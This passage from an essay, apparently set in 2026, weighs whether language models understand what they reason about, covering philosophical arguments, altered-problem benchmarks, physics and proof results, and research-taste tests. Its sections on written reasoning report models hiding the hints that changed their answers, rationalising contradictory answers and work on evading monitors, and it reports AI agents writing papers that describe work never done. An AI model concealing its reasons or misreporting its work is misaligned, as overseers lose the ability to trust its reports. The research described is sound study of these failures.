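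Removing stored facts does more harm to reasoning that has to link remembered facts. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Without a supporting text, a model that no longer has the director's name stored can't go on to find the birthplace. Adding a memory network of equal size raised Pythia's scores on these tests by an average of 1.7 and 3.0 points, respectively. A database could also supply such links, because the question indicates what to look up.

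The doctor's problem is harder because the patient's complaint doesn't mention iron overload. *HRM-Text* suggests combining a small reasoning model with an external store of facts, but the store helps only if the model can produce the right query. None of these experiments removed a capable model's knowledge of a subject, gave it a reference library and tested whether it could still work out what to look up.

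## Whether fluent reasoning shows understanding

A model that solved an unfamiliar problem with the help of a reference library would have substance in the sense used here, because it would have chosen correct steps that fit the problem. Many people would still ask whether it understood what it was doing. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "understand" means.

### Four positions on form and meaning

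The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against machine understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. The person receives questions in Chinese, looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. The person still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that following a program can't be enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules, do everything in their head and still understand no Chinese.

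Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect, so no test score can count against his argument. A critic has to challenge his reasoning or show that understanding in people depends only on how the brain's parts are organised, whereas Searle thought the biology mattered too.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its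 meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate.

If this position is right, a system trained only on form should fail at new requests that depend on the world, so success at such requests would count against the position. Today's leading models are a poor test, though, because they have also learned from images, from tools and from checkers that run their code. Bender and Koller accept that data of this kind could teach meaning.

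*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) starts from the neuroscientific finding that some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can still do arithmetic and logic. The paper therefore separates formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to do things such as reason or follow a story. It judged the models of its time to be strong in formal competence and uneven in functional competence. Better scores can overturn that judgment. The distinction itself would be in doubt if every change that damaged a model's reasoning also damaged its grammar, and vice versa.

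Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend a position between these. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information with one's own intellectual capacities, and argue that this can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model that imitates someone thinking aloud, tests the result and corrects itself is reasoning, even if it understands nothing. They point out that people also learn many procedures by copying and use them without grasping the principles. But they think a model without common sense or contact with the world will remain brittle and make mistakes no person would.

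Part of this is true by definition, and someone who thinks reasoning requires understanding will reject the definition. The rest is open to evidence. If a model's written steps had no effect on its answers, then it would not be solving problems by imitating thinking aloud. And if models became as reliable as good human reasoners, there would be fewer failures for a lack of understanding to explain. Kempt and Lavie concede something close to this when they discuss the argument that models can't reason about causes.

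### Familiar problems with something changed

A model may have learned a rule or only the cases that come up often. To find out which, researchers change a familiar problem so that the rule still gives the right answer but the memorised answer is wrong.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on variants of familiar tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, it is 100. The last digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, which is written as 10, so the last digit of the answer is 0 and 1 carries over. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance on many of the variants but consistently worse than on the usual versions. This is evidence that their skill depended partly on familiarity. It doesn't show that they had no rule at all, because most people would also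 be slower and make more mistakes in base 9.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered scores, though very little for the strongest models. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A careless pupil might make the same mistake, assuming that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason.

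These results describe models that are two or three years old, and school problems no longer distinguish the leading models. Newer tests use harder tasks. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small games whose rules it has to work out by acting. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat people's efficiency on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, although the test's makers had expected even successful models to need far more actions than people. *PHYRD* (2026) includes 43 physics problems that alter a condition in a published piece of theory and require the model to work out the consequences. The remaining failures on these problems include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as slips in algebra.

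### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of this kind, although it was not designed as one. It asked specialists for the hardest research problems they could offer whose answers could be checked but not guessed or looked up. Many of the specialists modified a calculation from one of their own recent papers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and physicists in neighbouring fields much longer.

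One example is to calculate the Page time, a quantity in the theory of black holes, in four dimensions of spacetime. The published paper had worked in five. A solver has to find or reconstruct the equations, adapt them, and solve them numerically, taking special care at the end points. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

Five agents, each a model with tools for writing and running programs, attempted all 50 problems without hints, once with web access and once without.

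| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra cost less than \$3 per problem. With web access, it missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. That problem required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and depended on a liberal reading of the question. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several more errors, but when the specialists looked again, they found the mistakes in their own solutions. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues had reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that their research-level problems were mostly unsolved.

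The weaker agents copied published results without adapting them, which is the failure that altered problems are meant to expose. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM found the published paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Even Opus once took its starting data from a related paper when the question specified different data, though only when it could search the web. GPT-6 Astra adapted the published work correctly in these cases, and it could not have produced the right numbers by writing text that merely resembles a physics paper.

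The test does not separate reasoning from knowledge. Several problems need formulas that a person would have to look up, yet accuracy hardly changed without web access. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to have both an expert's facts and an expert's skill in using them, and we can't tell from its score how it would do with the skill alone.

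Each agent attempted the set once in each condition, so small differences mean little. Some specialists had used AI while preparing their solutions, so answers may have leaked. The problems are also what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Tests that alter problems start from something a model can do, whereas *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from something a model can explain. GPT-4o correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

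Their argument is about what exams measure. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and every poem too. A few well-chosen questions can therefore show that a person has understood. Let $f^*(x)$ record whether an example $x$ truly fits the concept, and let $f(x)$ record how someone interprets it. A keystone set $S$ is a small set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having the right interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Russian legend, if

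$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

If a model can pass an exam made for people and still have the concept wrong, the exam is not a valid test of that model.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to say whether an example fitted it, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table gives the share of wrong answers on each task after a correct definition. For the first task, the paper reports an overall rate of 0.55, but it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The actual share of errors is therefore about 27.5%.

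| Model | Classifying examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked them whether it was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in fewer than 2% of cases.

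A second procedure needs no human marking. A model that has answered a question correctly writes related questions, answers them, and later grades its own answers. The grades conflicted with the answers 31% of the time on average. The paper doubles this rate to 0.62 and calls the result a lower bound on potemkins. The doubled number is not a strict minimum for the share of questions misunderstood. A vague question could also produce a conflicting grade without any fixed misunderstanding.

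A larger gap in the argument is that no group of people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for a failed rhyme but less so for the psychology examples, where models had to spot biases such as the sunk cost fallacy in Reddit posts. Many students who know the definition would probably make mistakes there too. The researchers did check whether a definition was too easy a keystone. Requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition improved later performance only modestly.

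Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can often give a fact in one format but not in another, so defining a concept and applying it may draw on partly different parts of the network. This could explain the gap between the two. A person's knowledge may be uneven in this way too, but exams rely on it not being very uneven.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. But the method still shows why a correct explanation alone is weak evidence of understanding. That is a reason to give more weight to TheoPhysEval, where an agent had to apply a technique and got no credit for explaining it.

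### Whether the written steps produce the answer

If a reasoning trace records how a model reached its answer, changing the trace should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut traces short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and then asked for the answer. If a model gives the same answer after a quarter of its trace, it didn't need the rest. The answer depended heavily on the trace for some tasks and hardly at all for others. A strong model can probably solve the coach problem before it writes anything, and would still answer 4 if someone deleted the adults from its trace.

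Another test gives a model a reason to change its answer, then checks whether its reasoning trace mentions that reason. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

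Models also rationalise without any planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

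These failures all involve questions that a model can answer without working through the steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish traces that justify an answer the model has already reached from traces that carry out a computation the model can't do in one go. When they made the hidden task hard enough to need several steps, the steps appeared in the trace. The trace of a long physics calculation is presumably of the second kind.

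Even when written reasoning helps a model, the meaning of the words may not matter. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 experiment in which a model solved certain tasks as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written reasoning, but failed when it had neither. The filler gave the network room to compute. Filler doesn't always help, though. Placeholder tokens did not improve Llama's results on the Countdown puzzles.

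The reports that AI agents write after long projects raise a more recent problem. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the resulting 135 papers failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because they described work the system had not done or gave figures that didn't match its logs. GPT-6 Astra, which also judged the papers, had the best record, with 11 of its 15 passing. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Still, a mismatch between a paper and a log is fairly easy to verify, and it means that a research report can be polished and fluent with little actual work to support it.

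A model can understand a problem and still describe its reasoning badly, as people can. The strongest evidence of understanding therefore comes from results that someone can check without trusting the model's account of them.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers such a check in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its centre, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, contrasts the kernel's literal, rule-bound method with a language model's statistical one. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

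Suppose someone tries to prove in Lean that three coaches have room for 148 people. They would have to derive that 148 is at most 144, and Lean would reject every attempt. Adding the comment "Wait, let me check that" would make no difference, because Lean ignores comments. But if they left out the adults and proved that three coaches have room for 140 people, Lean would accept the proof. The mistake is in the statement, and Lean can't check how many people are going on the trip.

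On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. They had run several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The checks also confirmed that the proof used no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

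It was one of several successes. In September an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. This took 88 hours, with thousands of agents working in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from a run in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and about three hours of computation each, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can be.

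Style can't explain a proof of an open problem that a proof checker has verified. Style can make readers trust an argument or overlook a gap, but it doesn't affect whether the checker accepts a proof. The model can't have copied the proof either, because an open problem has no known proof. It may have borrowed many pieces from the literature, as mathematicians do, but someone or something had to choose the pieces and fit them together.

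Blind trial and error is not enough to find a long proof, even with Lean's feedback. Lean reports which step fails, which helps a model a great deal with repairs, but its error messages rarely reveal that a valid step leads nowhere. If a proof needs 100 decisions and each has ten plausible options, there are $10^{100}$ combinations. A system that finds such a proof in days must be choosing steps far better than chance, which is what substance means here.

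This credits the whole system, including the checker and any people who steered it. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered the search towards certain approaches, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's October collection is better evidence of what a model can do without steering.

### When the proof and the account of it differ

A checked proof guarantees only the statement written in the code. After OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says the models may have found two different proofs. If so, the paper, the part people can read, did not explain the argument that Lean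 had checked.

The statement proved can also be weaker than the one announced. OpenAI said in October that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the released code proves a weak kind of existence that the official description of the problem specifically excludes. As in the coach problem, a flawless proof can come with a wrong claim about what it proves. The Riemann proof avoids this difficulty because two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the standard statement.

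### What the results leave open

The autumn's results don't affect Searle's argument, because Searle already assumes perfect answers. They overturn the verdict that models are weak at formal reasoning, which Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues counted as part of functional competence, but they don't undermine the distinction between functional and formal linguistic competence. Mathematics is an awkward test of Bender and Koller's position, because much of a mathematical symbol's meaning lies in its relations to other symbols, which form can reveal, and because the models could also learn from checkers. The physics results are harder to reconcile with the expectation that such systems will fail outside familiar text. Kempt and Lavie, whose examples come from models of 2024 and 2025, would have to look for brittleness outside long technical calculations.

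Mathematicians have meanwhile been arguing about their own understanding. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems but say that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be useful because whoever solved it had almost certainly found a new idea, which others could then simplify and teach. The Riemann proof came before full understanding of it. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all its arguments, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody does (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

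Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can absorb. On this view, understanding is selective and its standards change.

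The declaration bears on how to look for understanding in the models, though it doesn't say they lack it. If solving a problem is a proxy for insight in people, one would want to see other signs of insight in a model, such as isolating the new idea in a long proof, explaining it briefly, or identifying which question to ask next. Alpöge and Claude's argument does extend to a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that the method is somewhat general.

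The evidence of understanding is weakest in how models choose questions. From experience, Chandra and colleagues have the impression that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and that the new problems agents propose dwell on details a physicist would find dull. Anthropic found something similar when specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2 in biology exercises. Its report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a minor variation.

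*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed clearly and the researchers were confident. Since one model wrote all the proposals, they probably differed little in fluency, so a judge that relied on style would have had little basis for choosing between them.

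The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong at other tasks, were close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one addressed it. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little, and almost every score was statistically compatible with guessing.

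Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got a much more favourable result with a different kind of test. A model received a fixed AI research problem and designed one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results with less than half the computation, at about a thirtieth of their average cost. There were only eight tasks, and the uncertainty range is wide, from barely more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient.

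In TasteVal the model saw the result of each experiment and could change its approach, much as a model proving a theorem can use Lean to find which steps fail. But in TASTE it had to predict the value of a project that nobody had carried out. Models may lack the judgment for that, or they may only lack practice, since no checker can reward a good research idea during training.

*TASTE* also gave the models less to work with than it gave the researchers. One reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that the conditions allowed a considered opinion, and the models had no colleague to argue with. Discussion mattered a good deal for the researchers, whose estimated agreement was 53% before they talked and before Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgments. The labels record what experienced researchers prefer, so a model could correctly predict which of two projects would succeed and still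 be marked wrong.
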